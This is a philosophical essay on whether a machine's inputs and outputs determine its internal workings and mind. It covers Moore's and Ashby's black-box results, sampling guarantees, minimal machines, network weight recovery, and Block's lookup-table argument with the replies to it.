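The experimenter can proceed by elimination. With n states, m inputs and p outputs, there are n^(nm) × pⁿ ways to fill in the machine's two tables. Dividing by n! removes the duplicates that differ only in the names of the states. Each machine might start in any of its n states, which multiplies the number of candidates by n. As long as two remaining candidates would behave differently, some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs will separate them and eliminate at least one. For five states, two inputs and two outputs, this gives at most about 13 million candidates and 117 million inputs, and a brain has far more than five states.

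People also fail the second condition. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby calls a state inaccessible if no input can bring the system back to it, and he points out that an organism's untrained state becomes inaccessible once it learns. A psychologist studying a species can start again with a new animal, but nobody can start again with a particular person.

Another of Moore's results shows why a second copy would be useful. Some facts about a machine's starting state are easy to establish with two copies and impossible to establish with one. A machine with four states is enough to show this:

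| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | D | C |
| B | 0 | A | C |
| C | 0 | D | D |
| D | 1 | B | B |

Suppose the machine starts in A. The experimenter has the table but sees only that the output is 0. Input 0 would send either A or C to D, and after that nothing could reveal whether the machine had started in A or C. Input 1 would send either A or B to C, and then nothing could reveal whether it had started in A or B. An experimenter with two copies of the machine could identify A by trying one input on each, because only A gives output 1 after input 0 and output 0 after input 1. Asking a person a question can likewise change how they answer the next one, so we can never check directly what they would have said if another question had come first.

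### A forty-bit password

Suppose a machine behaves exactly like a certain person until it receives one particular 40-bit string, the length of five typed characters at eight bits each, and then produces nonsense. There are 2⁴⁰ possible 40-bit strings, or about 1.1 × 10¹², so a billion random tries have less than a one in a thousand chance of finding the right one. At one try per second, finding it would take about 35,000 years on average.

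Moore's conditions, including the limit on the number of states, make the task finite but not practical. The machine can watch for a 40-bit password by remembering only how much of it has arrived so far, which takes less than six bits of extra memory. But to rule out every possible password, an experimenter's sequence must contain all 2⁴⁰ strings, so it must be more than a trillion digits long.

People also have rare responses of this kind. Someone may still turn round when they hear a nickname that nobody has used since they were six, and a copy without that response would pass every test that didn't include the nickname.

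### What sampling guarantees

Random testing does give a guarantee about ordinary inputs. It comes from computational learning theory, a field that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant helped to found in 1984. Suppose that a learner must choose its rule from a finite class H, which someone fixes before collecting any data. The experimenter draws m inputs independently from the realistic range, so that common inputs turn up more often than rare ones, and records the person's answers. The learner then picks a rule from H that fits all of them. If

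m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen rule will disagree with the person on no more than a fraction ε of new inputs from the same source.

In the proof, a rule is bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. The chance that a given bad rule fits one random sample is less than 1 − ε, so the chance that it fits all m is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that at least one fits all m samples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the formula.

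If 1,000 bits are enough to specify any rule in the class, then |H| = 2¹⁰⁰⁰. With ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 69,800 samples, which is modest for a class that large. Reducing δ to 0.0001 would add only about 460 samples, and halving ε would double the total.

The guarantee covers only average error, so the machine may still differ from the person in some cases. A machine with an error rate of 1 per cent could be wrong every time about a subject that makes up 1 per cent of the person's conversation, such as a brother who died. Excluding the 40-bit password would require an error rate below roughly one in a trillion, which would take about 7 × 10¹⁴ samples.

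The number of samples also depends on the class. A neural network with a billion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each can compute up to 2^(16,000,000,000) different rules, for which the formula gives about 1.1 trillion samples. That many is enough, though fewer may do in practice. If H contains every possible yes-or-no rule for 40-bit strings, the formula gives about 70 times as many samples as there are strings. The number is this large because the class includes every possible set of answers for the strings not sampled, and the samples are no evidence for one set over another. So the guarantee depends on limiting which rules the learner can choose from, as well as on the data.

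Samples from a person's life aren't independent either, because each remark in a conversation depends on the ones before it. A copy's replies would also affect what people said to it next, so it might soon receive inputs unlike those in its training data.

Stronger guarantees are possible when the exact form of the machine is known. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, studied neural networks whose outputs are analytic, a strong kind of smoothness that holds if the hidden units use curves such as tanh. For almost any choice of 2q + 1 test inputs, any two networks of the same known design with q adjustable numbers that agree exactly on those inputs agree on every input. The network described earlier, with 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, has about 102,000 adjustable numbers, so about 204,000 tests would be enough.

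This fails for networks of ReLU units, a very common type that outputs zero for negative values and leaves positive ones unchanged. Three such units can produce a function that is zero everywhere except for a narrow triangular bump. However many inputs the experimenter tests, a bump can fit between them, so the tests can miss it just as random testing can miss the password. For these networks Sarangi and colleagues could prove only a sampling guarantee like the one above. Even the result for smooth networks assumes a known design and exact outputs, and no formula with q adjustable numbers is known to describe a person.

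### The minimal machine

Suppose two machines give the same outputs for every possible input history, which no finite test could establish without further assumptions. What must they have in common inside?

Two states are equivalent if every future sequence of inputs would produce the same outputs from both. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Canonical Functionalism*, give the example of a lift controller. It might use one memory register or another to record that the doors are open at floor 3 and a request is waiting from floor 7. The two states are equivalent if no button press, timeout or alarm could ever make the lift behave differently depending on which register was used.

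Merging all the equivalent states of a machine gives its minimal machine. For example, suppose the three odd-or-even devices run without limit and report after every digit. The adder's state is its total, which can be any whole number, but all even totals are equivalent, and so are all odd totals. The reader stores the whole string and now needs an endless table, but all strings with an even number of 1s are equivalent, and so are all strings with an odd number. Merging equivalent states leaves both devices with two states that work like the flipper's.

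The minimal machine can also be built directly from the input-output rule F, without opening anything:

1. For each input history u, take the rule F_u that gives the output after any further inputs v. That is, F_u(v) = F(u followed by v).
2. Assign two histories to the same state whenever they have the same F_u.
3. When an input i arrives, move from the state for u to the state for "u followed by i".
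4. In the state for u, output F(u).

Every deterministic machine with behaviour F can be simplified to the minimal machine. If two histories u and v bring a machine to the same state, its future behaviour must be the same after both, so F_u = F_v. Each state the machine can reach therefore corresponds to exactly one state of the minimal machine, and two reachable states are equivalent exactly when they correspond to the same one. Two machines with the same complete behaviour thus have the same minimal machine, apart from the names of the states.

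Kanai and Ma prove the theorem in much this way and acknowledge that the construction is classical. It is closely related to the Myhill–Nerode theorem of the 1950s, which implies that a finite machine can produce a behaviour only if there are finitely many different rules F_u. The number of different rules is the smallest number of states a machine with that behaviour can have.

A machine that exactly matches a person's behaviour must therefore keep every distinction between past inputs that affects a later output, however it is built. In the earlier example, a child learns where the spare key is and can still say so forty years later. "Under the mat" and "behind the shed" lead to different later answers, so an exact copy must be in a different state after hearing each. If a person can correctly answer 1,000 independent yes-or-no questions about their past, the copy needs at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states,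 or 1,000 bits of memory.

The theorem does not specify how the copy stores these distinctions or what steps it takes to use them. A lookup table meets the theorem's requirements if it has a row for every history and records the inputs so far. It preserves all the necessary distinctions and many unnecessary ones. The size of such a table raises other problems.

The theorem also depends on complete equivalence, since machines that behave almost identically can have very different minimal machines. For example, a copy that lacks the 40-bit password almost always agrees with the original, but the original's minimal machine may have about forty times as many states. Kanai and Ma describe complete equivalence as an idealisation and expect practical applications to need approximate or probabilistic versions.

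Restricting the machines to the realistic range causes a different problem, because the theorem's guarantee of a unique smallest machine depends on inputs that the person could never receive. Suppose a person would answer "yes" to both of two questions after history A, but "yes" to the first and "no" to the second after history B. After history C, only the first question can ever come up, and the person would answer "yes". The smallest copy can merge C with either A or B, so two different smallest machines match the person over the whole realistic range.

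### Applying the minimal machine to minds

Kanai and Ma call the minimal machine a system's "canonical functional structure". Their position, canonical functionalism, is that if consciousness depends on how a system functions, it depends on this structure. Two systems with the same structure would then share every aspect of consciousness that depends on function. Kanai and Ma don't claim to know which structures are conscious, or to have shown that functionalism is true.

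The minimal machine, which merges a system's equivalent states, is meant to answer the objection that computation depends on the observer. An observer can label one voltage "1" and another "0", or call some pattern of activity "red", and with enough freedom in the labelling can describe almost any object as running almost any program. If consciousness depended on such a description, it would depend on the observer. The minimal machine avoids this problem because, once someone has specified the inputs and outputs, what the system would do under each input determines which of its states are equivalent, whatever those states are called.

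A drawback of canonical functionalism is that it provides no information about internal processes beyond what behaviour already determines. Kanai and Ma distinguish it from behaviourism because it covers every possible response instead of only the actual ones, though behaviourists who appeal to dispositions also count responses that never occur. Because F alone determines the minimal machine, two systems with the same F must be judged the same way, whatever happens between input and output. When the inputs and outputs are those of a brain, canonical functionalism therefore gives the same result as input-output functionalism. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) uses the term "shallow functionalism" for views on which mental states depend only on behavioural functions.

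Kanai and Ma accept that a fully expanded lookup table has the same canonical structure as the person it copies, so someone who accepts functionalism but denies that the table is conscious has to name some further property that the table lacks. A few weeks later, in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) called the input-output construction incomplete and added internal mechanisms to it.

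The result also depends on what counts as an input or an output. If timing counts, the flipper and the reader have different minimal machines. If perturbations count as inputs, changing a stored digit can distinguish states that were equivalent before. Kanai and Ma say that a theory of consciousness has to specify which interactions matter. Much of the philosophical conclusion depends on this choice, which the mathematics does not determine.

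### Machines that Ashby could not tell apart

Ashby had drawn a similar conclusion about black boxes in 1956. He wrote that someone who works only from inputs and outputs can identify the mechanism only "up to an isomorphism". Two machines are isomorphic if renaming the inputs, states and outputs of one turns its transition table into the other's.

His main example pairs a mechanical device with an electrical one. In the mechanical device, an input shaft turns a heavy wheel through a spring, and the wheel dips into a trough of liquid that slows it down. In the electrical device, a variable voltage drives a current through a coil, a resistor and a capacitor, and a meter adds up the current that has passed. Both obey an equation of the form

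a z″ + b z′ + c z = w

where w is the input, z is the output, and z′ and z″ are the first and second rates of change of z. With suitable components, the two dials will show the same readings for every sequence of inputs. Ashby wrote that if one covered the central parts, no number of tests could distinguish the machines. The wheel's angle and speed correspond to the charge that has passed and the current, so the two devices share an internal process despite their different materials.

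Isomorphic machines can differ in more than material, however. In another of Ashby's examples, two quantities change in steps according to these rules:

next x = ½(x² + y²) + xy + y
next y = ½(x² + y²) + xy + x

Each quantity affects the other. Now describe the same system by the difference u = x − y and the sum v = x + y. The rules become:

next u = −u
next v = v + v²

In this form neither quantity affects the other. If x = 1 and y = 2, the next values are 6.5 and 5.5. Their difference is 1 and their sum is 12, which is what the second pair of rules gives for u = −1 and v = 3. An engineer could build one machine with two interacting parts and another with two separate parts, and the two would produce the same outputs if the second had a device that converted u and v back into x and y at the output. So anyone who thinks a mind requires its parts to interact cannot establish that interaction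 from behaviour alone.

A machine's behaviour also leaves its wiring uncertain. Ashby cites a result by the mathematician Claude Shannon about networks of relays, which are switches operated by electric currents. The obvious way to build a network that conducts only when two relays are both on is to put their contacts in series, but indefinitely many other networks behave the same way.

Ashby also described a looser relation, homomorphism, in which one machine becomes isomorphic to another when an observer stops distinguishing some of its states. The minimal machine is related in this way to every machine with the same behaviour. He thought biologists always simplify this much. Someone watching a bird build a nest, for example, doesn't record the activity of its neurons. A person and an exact behavioural copy would share a simplified description of this kind, but it might leave out almost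 everything a neuroscientist or a programmer would want to know.

### Recovering the weights of a network

Some theorems recover much more of the inside by assuming more about the machine. In *Uniqueness of the weights for minimal feedforward nets with a given input-output map* (1992), the mathematician Héctor Sussmann considered networks with one hidden layer, as in the earlier formula for neural networks, with tanh as the curve σ. He showed that if two such networks compute the same function, and neither has more units than it needs, their weights are the same apart from two trivial changes. One is reordering the hidden units. The other is reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights, its constant b and its outgoing weight, which leaves the function unchanged because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). A network with three hidden units therefore has 3! × 2³ = 48 equivalent versions, which all do essentially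 the same calculation.

Charles Fefferman extended this to networks with many layers in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994). As *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) explains, the function determines a tanh network up to obvious changes of this kind if the network meets certain "genericity conditions". These exclude coincidences such as weights that are exactly zero. Fefferman's proof extends the function to complex numbers, where tanh becomes infinite at regularly spaced points, and uses the pattern of such points to reconstruct the layers.

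This is an exception to the general rule that behaviour does not determine the internal process, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. Without the minimality requirement, uniqueness no longer holds. A single unit with outgoing weight 3 has the same effect as two otherwise identical units whose outgoing weights add up to 3, such as 1 and 2. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) studies networks with redundant units of this kind.

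The theorems also require exact knowledge of the function, because very different networks can closely approximate the same function. Above all, they assume that the box contains a tanh network. A lookup table could match such a network's outputs to any measurable precision and have no weights to recover. Applying the method to a person's responses could at best yield the weights of a network that responds the same way, which would not show that the person's brain contains anything like it.

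### Recovering a model of the world

Another theorem assumes almost nothing about the machine's design but a good deal about its abilities. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the concept of a world model loosely defined. Richens and colleagues use the term for a set of estimates of the probability that a given action in a given state of the environment leads to a given next state.

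They assume an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can see. The probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal may consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who knows how the agent would act can then estimate each P with an error of at most

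√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for n = 101 and 0.007 for n = 10,001.

The method gives the agent either-or choices. Suppose a robot can press a sticky switch that works with some unknown probability. Before pressing it 100 times, the robot must commit to aiming for either at most k successes or more than k. A competent robot picks the more likely outcome. If its choice changes when k reaches about 70, the switch works about 70 per cent of the time. An observer can therefore infer the probability from the robot's choices, even if nobody can find a number like 0.7 in its memory.

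Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's conditions, but the researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. This error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. By contrast, the researchers proved that nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from an agent that is good only at achieving immediate results.

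The theorem improves on an earlier attempt by Ashby and Roger Conant, who argued in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the argument shows only that, under strong assumptions, the regulator responds to each state in a fixed way. A regulator that did the same thing in every state would meet that condition, but it would be odd to call it a model.

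The new theorem's assumptions don't fit a person's circumstances well. People see only a small part of their surroundings, and many changes, such as a death, are irreversible. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to learn if it could not see the whole environment. They also say the theorem shows that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

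Even if the theorem applied to people, it would recover facts about the world rather than the steps by which a person thinks. Two agents competent in the same environment must encode similar probabilities because those probabilities are true of the environment. The proof uses only the agent's choices, so it applies equally to an agent that plans ahead and one that looks up every action in a table.

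## The machine that answers from a table

A lookup table with a row for every possible history of inputs would behave exactly like the person it copies, but it would only retrieve answers. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy raised this problem for Turing's definition of thinking in 1956, in the preface to *Automata Studies*. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, quotes their remark that a machine could in principle store a reply, chosen however its designer likes, for every possible input. With suitable replies, the machine would satisfy Turing's definition but not our ordinary idea of thinking. Shannon and McCarthy thought that a definition of thinking had to refer to how the machine arrives at its replies.

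### Block's target

Block developed the objection in 1981. He first repaired the behaviourist's criterion of intelligence so that nobody could say he had refuted a weak version. Philosophers had already raised several objections to behaviourism. One was that a desire alone doesn't determine what someone will do, since a person who wants an ice cream will reach for one only if they recognise it and have no stronger reason to refuse. Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain but never show it. A paralysed person may also be in pain and unable to show it.

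Block noticed that these cases are weak objections to the claim that the right behaviour is sufficient for intelligence. An actor can fake pain without feeling any, but it is hard to see how something could fake intelligence perfectly, in reply to any question, without having it. He replaced dispositions with capacities to deal with paralysis and with people who play dumb. A capacity adds an internal condition to each conditional in a disposition, so that it reads "if the system is in state s and input i occurs, it emits o", where s may include a working voice and a wish to answer. The revised criterion, which he called the neo-Turing Test conception, identifies intelligence with the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Block let the behaviourist assume a definition of "sensible" that doesn't mention minds, though he doubted anyone could supply one.

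### The stored conversations

Block's machine meets this criterion. Its programmers list all the strings of sentences that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's contributions are sensible throughout. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

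A second version stores a tree. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, then add a branch below that reply for each possible next remark, and so on until the hour is up. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what one particular person, such as Block's fictional Aunt Bertha, would say. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, adds that each reply must come with a schedule for typing its characters. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a machine that answered both instantly would reveal that it wasn't her.

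Block wrote that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun and put it in the table. The machine differs from a two-way radio because the person at the far end of a radio link hears the question before answering. Block's programmers never hear the interrogator, so the capacity to reply belongs to the machine. He concluded that this capacity is not sufficient for intelligence. He held that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism.

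Block says in a note that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by cosmic accident. His verdict therefore doesn't depend on the programmers having done the thinking, although he does give an example of borrowed skill, in which a man plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. In Block's view, the machine lacks sufficiently rich information processing. He admits that he can't say much about what this richness is, but thinks he doesn't need to, because we can reject a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive without having a better one.

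Psychologism does not require an intelligent machine to work as people do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument rules out at least one kind of process but allows many others.

### A body run by spreadsheets

The same idea extends from conversation to everything a person does. In Pelczar's version, surgeons remove a person's brain and fit radio links to the severed nerve endings so that a computer can control the body. The computer runs a workbook of numbered spreadsheets with three columns each. At each moment, it converts the signals from the sense organs into a code and finds that code in the first column of the open sheet. The second column gives the code for the signals to send to the muscles, and the third gives the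 number of the sheet to open next.

In the following simplified example, each row handles a whole remark instead of a momentary pattern of signals.

| Open sheet | Input | Output | Next sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The key is under the mat." | "Thanks." | 2 |
| 1 | "Where is the key?" | "I don't know." | 3 |
| 2 | "Where is the key?" | "Under the mat." | 4 |
| 3 | "Where is the key?" | "I still don't know." | 5 |

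The number of the open sheet is the machine's state. Pelczar points out that with only one sheet, the body would always respond the same way to the same input and could never learn.

Philosophers call this creature Blockhead. Mainstream functionalists say it has no mind, while input-output functionalists such as Pelczar say its mind is indistinguishable from the original person's. McDermott doubts that anyone can properly specify such a workbook, because it would have to anticipate everything that could physically happen near the body, including a jet passing overhead or a ping-pong opponent's shots. He therefore limits his discussion to typed conversation, where the number of possibilities is already very large.

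### Counting the conversations

If an interrogator asks ten questions of twenty words each, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible strings for each question and (10⁸⁰)¹⁰, or 10⁸⁰⁰, possible sequences of ten. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table that stored one reply on every atom would have room only for replies to the first question.

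Most of these strings are gibberish, but the table would still be enormous without them. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. Ten such questions give 10¹⁵⁰ possible sequences, and a conversation of a hundred such sentences gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰. In any case, an interrogator can type gibberish, and a machine that meets Block's criterion must respond to it sensibly.

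McDermott's estimate is larger because he allows longer remarks. He restricts the interrogator mostly to common words, with a few invented ones and a little punctuation, but this still leaves about 3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs per turn. Over fifty turns, the table would need more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ entries. The machine could record its current place in such a tree in a few kilobytes, but the list of replies could never fit in the universe.

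### Adding without a table

One response is that we can learn nothing about machines that can exist from one that cannot. The computer scientist Hector Levesque developed this idea in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), using an example simple enough to analyse completely. A person who cannot add sits in a room with a book, Book A, and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. The book has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on until they reach a page with the sum printed on it. Levesque agrees that someone who uses Book A is not adding, but the book cannot exist because it would need 10²⁰⁰ entries.

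Book B is a pamphlet containing a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits and four short procedures for using it. To add 7 to 058, for example, the person looks up 7 and 8 and finds 15, so the last digit is 5. They look up the carried 1 with the 5 and find 06, so the middle digit is 6. Finally, they look up 0 and 0, which makes the answer 065. Repeating this down all ten columns takes 600 lookups. The procedures and the table's 100 entries replace a table of 10²⁰⁰ entries.

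Levesque claims that anyone who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition. Since no device can store all the answers, a device that gets them right has to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results. If its procedure uses no outside help and extends easily to other lists, Levesque would call it addition, however strange it looked. His target was John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man converses in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding a word. Levesque argues that conversation in Chinese is much more complex than these sums, so it is even less plausible that someone could fake it.

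The argument is convincing for addition but weaker for conversation. We know what addition is, so we can see that any general procedure for getting correct sums is a way of adding. Nobody has an equally clear account of understanding Chinese, and Levesque admits that we can only "wave our hands" about a book for it. The inputs also differ, since a table with 10²⁰ of the sums would almost never contain the answer to a randomly chosen list, whereas a small table of replies to greetings and remarks about the weather would often be useful. But the small table would soon lack a reply, because most conversations quickly reach a combination of remarks that nobody has made before.

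### A test that excludes memorising

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is conceivable, and therefore that passing a test does not logically guarantee intelligence. He proposes a slightly weaker standard, the interactive proof, which computer scientists introduced in 1985. In such a proof, a prover answers random challenges until the chance that a false claim has survived is extremely small.

Suppose Peter claims that two huge networks of points and lines have different structures, and Victoria cannot check this herself. She secretly chooses one, scrambles its labels, shows him the result and asks which network it was. If the structures differ, Peter can tell, given enough computing power. If they are the same, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is less than one in a million.

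Random questions can establish a general capacity in a similar way. Suppose a machine counts as having the capacity if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible inputs, and the examiner accepts it if it responds sensibly to more than three quarters of k randomly chosen inputs. The probability of accepting a machine without the capacity is then less than e^(−k/16), which is about one in 500 for 100 inputs and one in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

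A large enough table would have this capacity, so Shieber adds to Block's criterion the condition that the machine's storage must not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. A full table fails this condition because each further exchange multiplies its size. If the test is too long for any table that could physically exist, the examiner knows without looking inside that whatever passes is not a table. According to Levesque, Shieber estimated how many bits it is physically possible to store and always found far too few for Book A. In 2014, Shieber argued that the time signals take to travel through so large a store further shortens the longest test a table could pass.

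The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the same issue in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Complexity theory studies how the time and storage a task requires grow with the size of the input. Aaronson argued that a finite table could in principle pass any test of fixed length, so someone who says that no computer could pass must mean that none could pass with a feasible amount of time and storage.

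These arguments rule out memorising, but they don't show that every other machine that passes is intelligent. Shieber says that he has answered only Block's objection and that another might succeed. His sampling argument covers only most inputs, so it would not detect a rare failure like the forty-bit password.

### Whether it matters that the table is impossible

Block had anticipated the objection that the table would be too large to exist, and replied that the machine only needs to be logically possible. A behaviourist who says that intelligence is a capacity for sensible replies is making a claim about a concept, and one coherent counterexample is enough to refute it. The laws of physics that forbid the table limit how much information can be stored and have no bearing on what intelligence is.

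He also suggested that something like his machine might be physically possible after all. Matter in some region of the universe might be infinitely divisible, or the test might use Basic English, which has only 850 words. Using Basic English helps very little, because ten questions of twenty words would still allow about 10⁵⁸⁶ sequences.

His main reply succeeds against defining intelligence by good conversation, but not against the view that good conversation is strong evidence of intelligence. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, think Turing claimed only that, in the actual world, machines that do well in the imitation game think. No machine that passes a long, unrestricted test in the actual world is a full table, so the fact that we can conceive of such a table gives us little reason to doubt that a machine that passes is thinking.

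A behaviourist could try to save the definition by requiring the machine to avoid an exponential explosion of search. Block credits this proposal to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, but answers that it abandons behaviourism because it sets a condition on the internal process. He also finds the condition unclear. Some version of the table might qualify if the machine only has to postpone the explosion until the test is over. Requiring it to avoid the explosion altogether might exclude people too, since our own methods may also become unmanageable on long enough tasks. Shieber replies that his version of the condition isn't arbitrary, because it rules out only memorising. Block seems right that the condition concerns process, but behaviour can still be evidence about process, as Shieber argues.

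Pelczar objects to any such condition. He thinks an inefficient brain could still support a mind, just as an animal can control its temperature even if doing so takes a lot of energy. Our own brains are presumably less efficient than some conceivable brains with the same abilities, and we don't doubt our intelligence because of it. If he is right, the table's size explains why Blockhead will never exist, but it is no reason to think Blockhead would lack a mind.

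### Where the table would come from

McDermott questions whether the table would be mindless, and first asks how it could be made. If an actor pretends to be Aunt Bertha and answers the judge directly, the judge is talking to a person. If a huge crowd of actors instead records a reply to each possible next remark, and the judge receives the one that fits, the judge is still talking to actors, after a short delay. The crowd could work two remarks ahead, then three, and finally record the entire conversation tree in advance. McDermott sees no point at which the replies stop being the actors' own, so he disqualifies any table made this way.

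He then describes how to make the table automatically. Suppose psychologists have a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind accurately, apart perhaps from conscious experience. Software that makes programs run faster often works out results in advance, and the same techniques could be applied without limit. The software would replace "read a remark and react to it" with a separate branch for each possible remark, calculate the reaction in each branch, store the reply, and repeat this for the next remark. Because the conversation lasts only an hour, the process ends, and the result is equivalent to Block's table. In the same way, unrolling the flipper for every string of three digits produces the reader with its eight-row table.

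Each step preserves the program's behaviour, and McDermott finds no step at which it would plausibly lose its intelligence. He concludes that if the original model has beliefs, we cannot simply dismiss the possibility that the table has them too.

But the flipper and the reader work quite differently, even though a series of harmless steps leads from one to the other. McDermott's method also has a problem he raises about the actors. To fill in the replies, the software has to work out how the model would react in every possible conversation, which apparently means running the model, or doing equivalent work, an enormous number of times. If the model thinks when it runs, the thinking may have happened while the table was being made, and the table may be only a recording of it.

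### What limited storage requires

Real machines have far too little storage to hold a separate reply to every conversation. A machine with 10¹⁵ bits could hold separate replies to fewer than one in 10⁷⁸⁰ of the ten-question sequences. It must produce nearly all its replies from parts it reuses, as Book B does with its hundred sums.

McDermott gives the example of a judge who says, "My name is Pradeep", and later asks for the name. A pure table needs a separate set of branches for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A program can instead store the name and insert it into the reply, so one set of branches works for every name. Block suggested that programmers might find many tricks for shrinking the table without making it any smarter. McDermott answers that storing a name in this way is already ordinary programming, and that finding enough such tricks to make the table a practical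 size would amount to solving the hard problems of artificial intelligence.

A machine with limited storage and a wide enough range of good answers must therefore have some general procedure, but it need not be the human one. Levesque's examples of ways to add include working with pairs of digits and sliding one ruler along another. He also mentions a method of multiplication, discovered in 1962, that needs far fewer steps than the one children learn. Block describes a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the movements of all the particles in their body. It would need no table of conversations, and could in principle continue for a year with the same equipment. He suspects that even this machine would not be intelligent, but admits he has not fully argued the point.

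The distinction applies to current machines. McDermott wrote in 2013 that no program had come close to passing Turing's test. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, reports that some people now believe language models have passed it but disagree about whether this is a sign of intelligence. A model with a trillion adjustable 16-bit numbers stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which is too few to hold Block's table. It could still have memorised many common exchanges, and we can't tell from its size alone what procedures it uses for the rest.

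### Causes and the demon's notebook

The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, in a passage that Pelczar quotes, argue that the table lacks a mind because its earlier states play the wrong kind of role in causing its later ones. How a person responds on Tuesday depends on the state they were in on Monday and on what they have experienced and thought about since. Almost everything in the table was fixed beforehand, and only the active place in the tree changes.

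Pelczar replies that the table's later responses do depend on its earlier states. In the example with the key, the machine answers "Under the mat" because sheet 2 is open, and sheet 2 is open because someone gave the machine that information earlier. McDermott similarly says that the causal role of the table's states differs from that of an ordinary program's states in detail but not in kind. According to Pelczar, the remaining difference is that someone wrote down all the table's possible responses in advance.

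To show that this is irrelevant, Pelczar imagines a demon who writes down in a notebook, before a man's birth, every way the man's brain could respond at each moment of his life. The notebook obviously doesn't prevent the man from having a mind. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson could object that the notebook, unlike the spreadsheets, has no effect on what happens. So Pelczar changes the story so that each state of the brain can't cause the next, and the demon consults the notebook and puts the brain into the right state at every moment. Pelczar thinks the man would still have all his beliefs and desires, and that his brain would no longer differ in any important way from Blockhead's.

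The notebook example is a good reply to the objection about writing things down in advance. It is less effective against someone who thinks internal organisation matters, because the demon keeps the man's whole brain and puts all its neurons into the states they would normally have been in, while Blockhead has no counterpart of most of those states. The man and Blockhead would also fail differently, as the flipper and the reader do. A person who forgot where the key is would answer many later questions differently, while a misprint in one cell of the table would change only one answer.

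## Arguments about thought and understanding

Block's conclusion that a machine answering from a table of stored replies is not intelligent rests on an intuition. Some philosophers who distrust this intuition have argued that belief, intelligence and understanding depend only on inputs and outputs. Anyone who accepts Block's conclusion still has to explain what the machine lacks.

### Judging others by their behaviour

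In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing answered that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. He wrote that people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks" instead of arguing about this continually. Saygin, Cicekli and Akman, in *Turing Test*, interpret this as a point about fairness, since we don't hold other people to so strict a standard.

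Turing also thought that questioning could distinguish understanding from repetition, as it does in an oral examination. He imagined a machine that had written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". When asked why it hadn't chosen a spring day, the machine answers that the line wouldn't scan. A winter's day would scan, but it says that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner mentions Christmas, it replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that kept answering this well "an easy contrivance".

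In *Can a machine be conscious?*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagines two robots that behave like people for a lifetime, only one of which also copies human anatomy down to the molecules. He asks what could justify crediting only that one with a mind. Some properties of the brain, such as its weight, clearly don't matter, and he thinks we could find out which ones do only by varying them and watching the resulting behaviour. His subject is consciousness, but the argument applies equally to thought.

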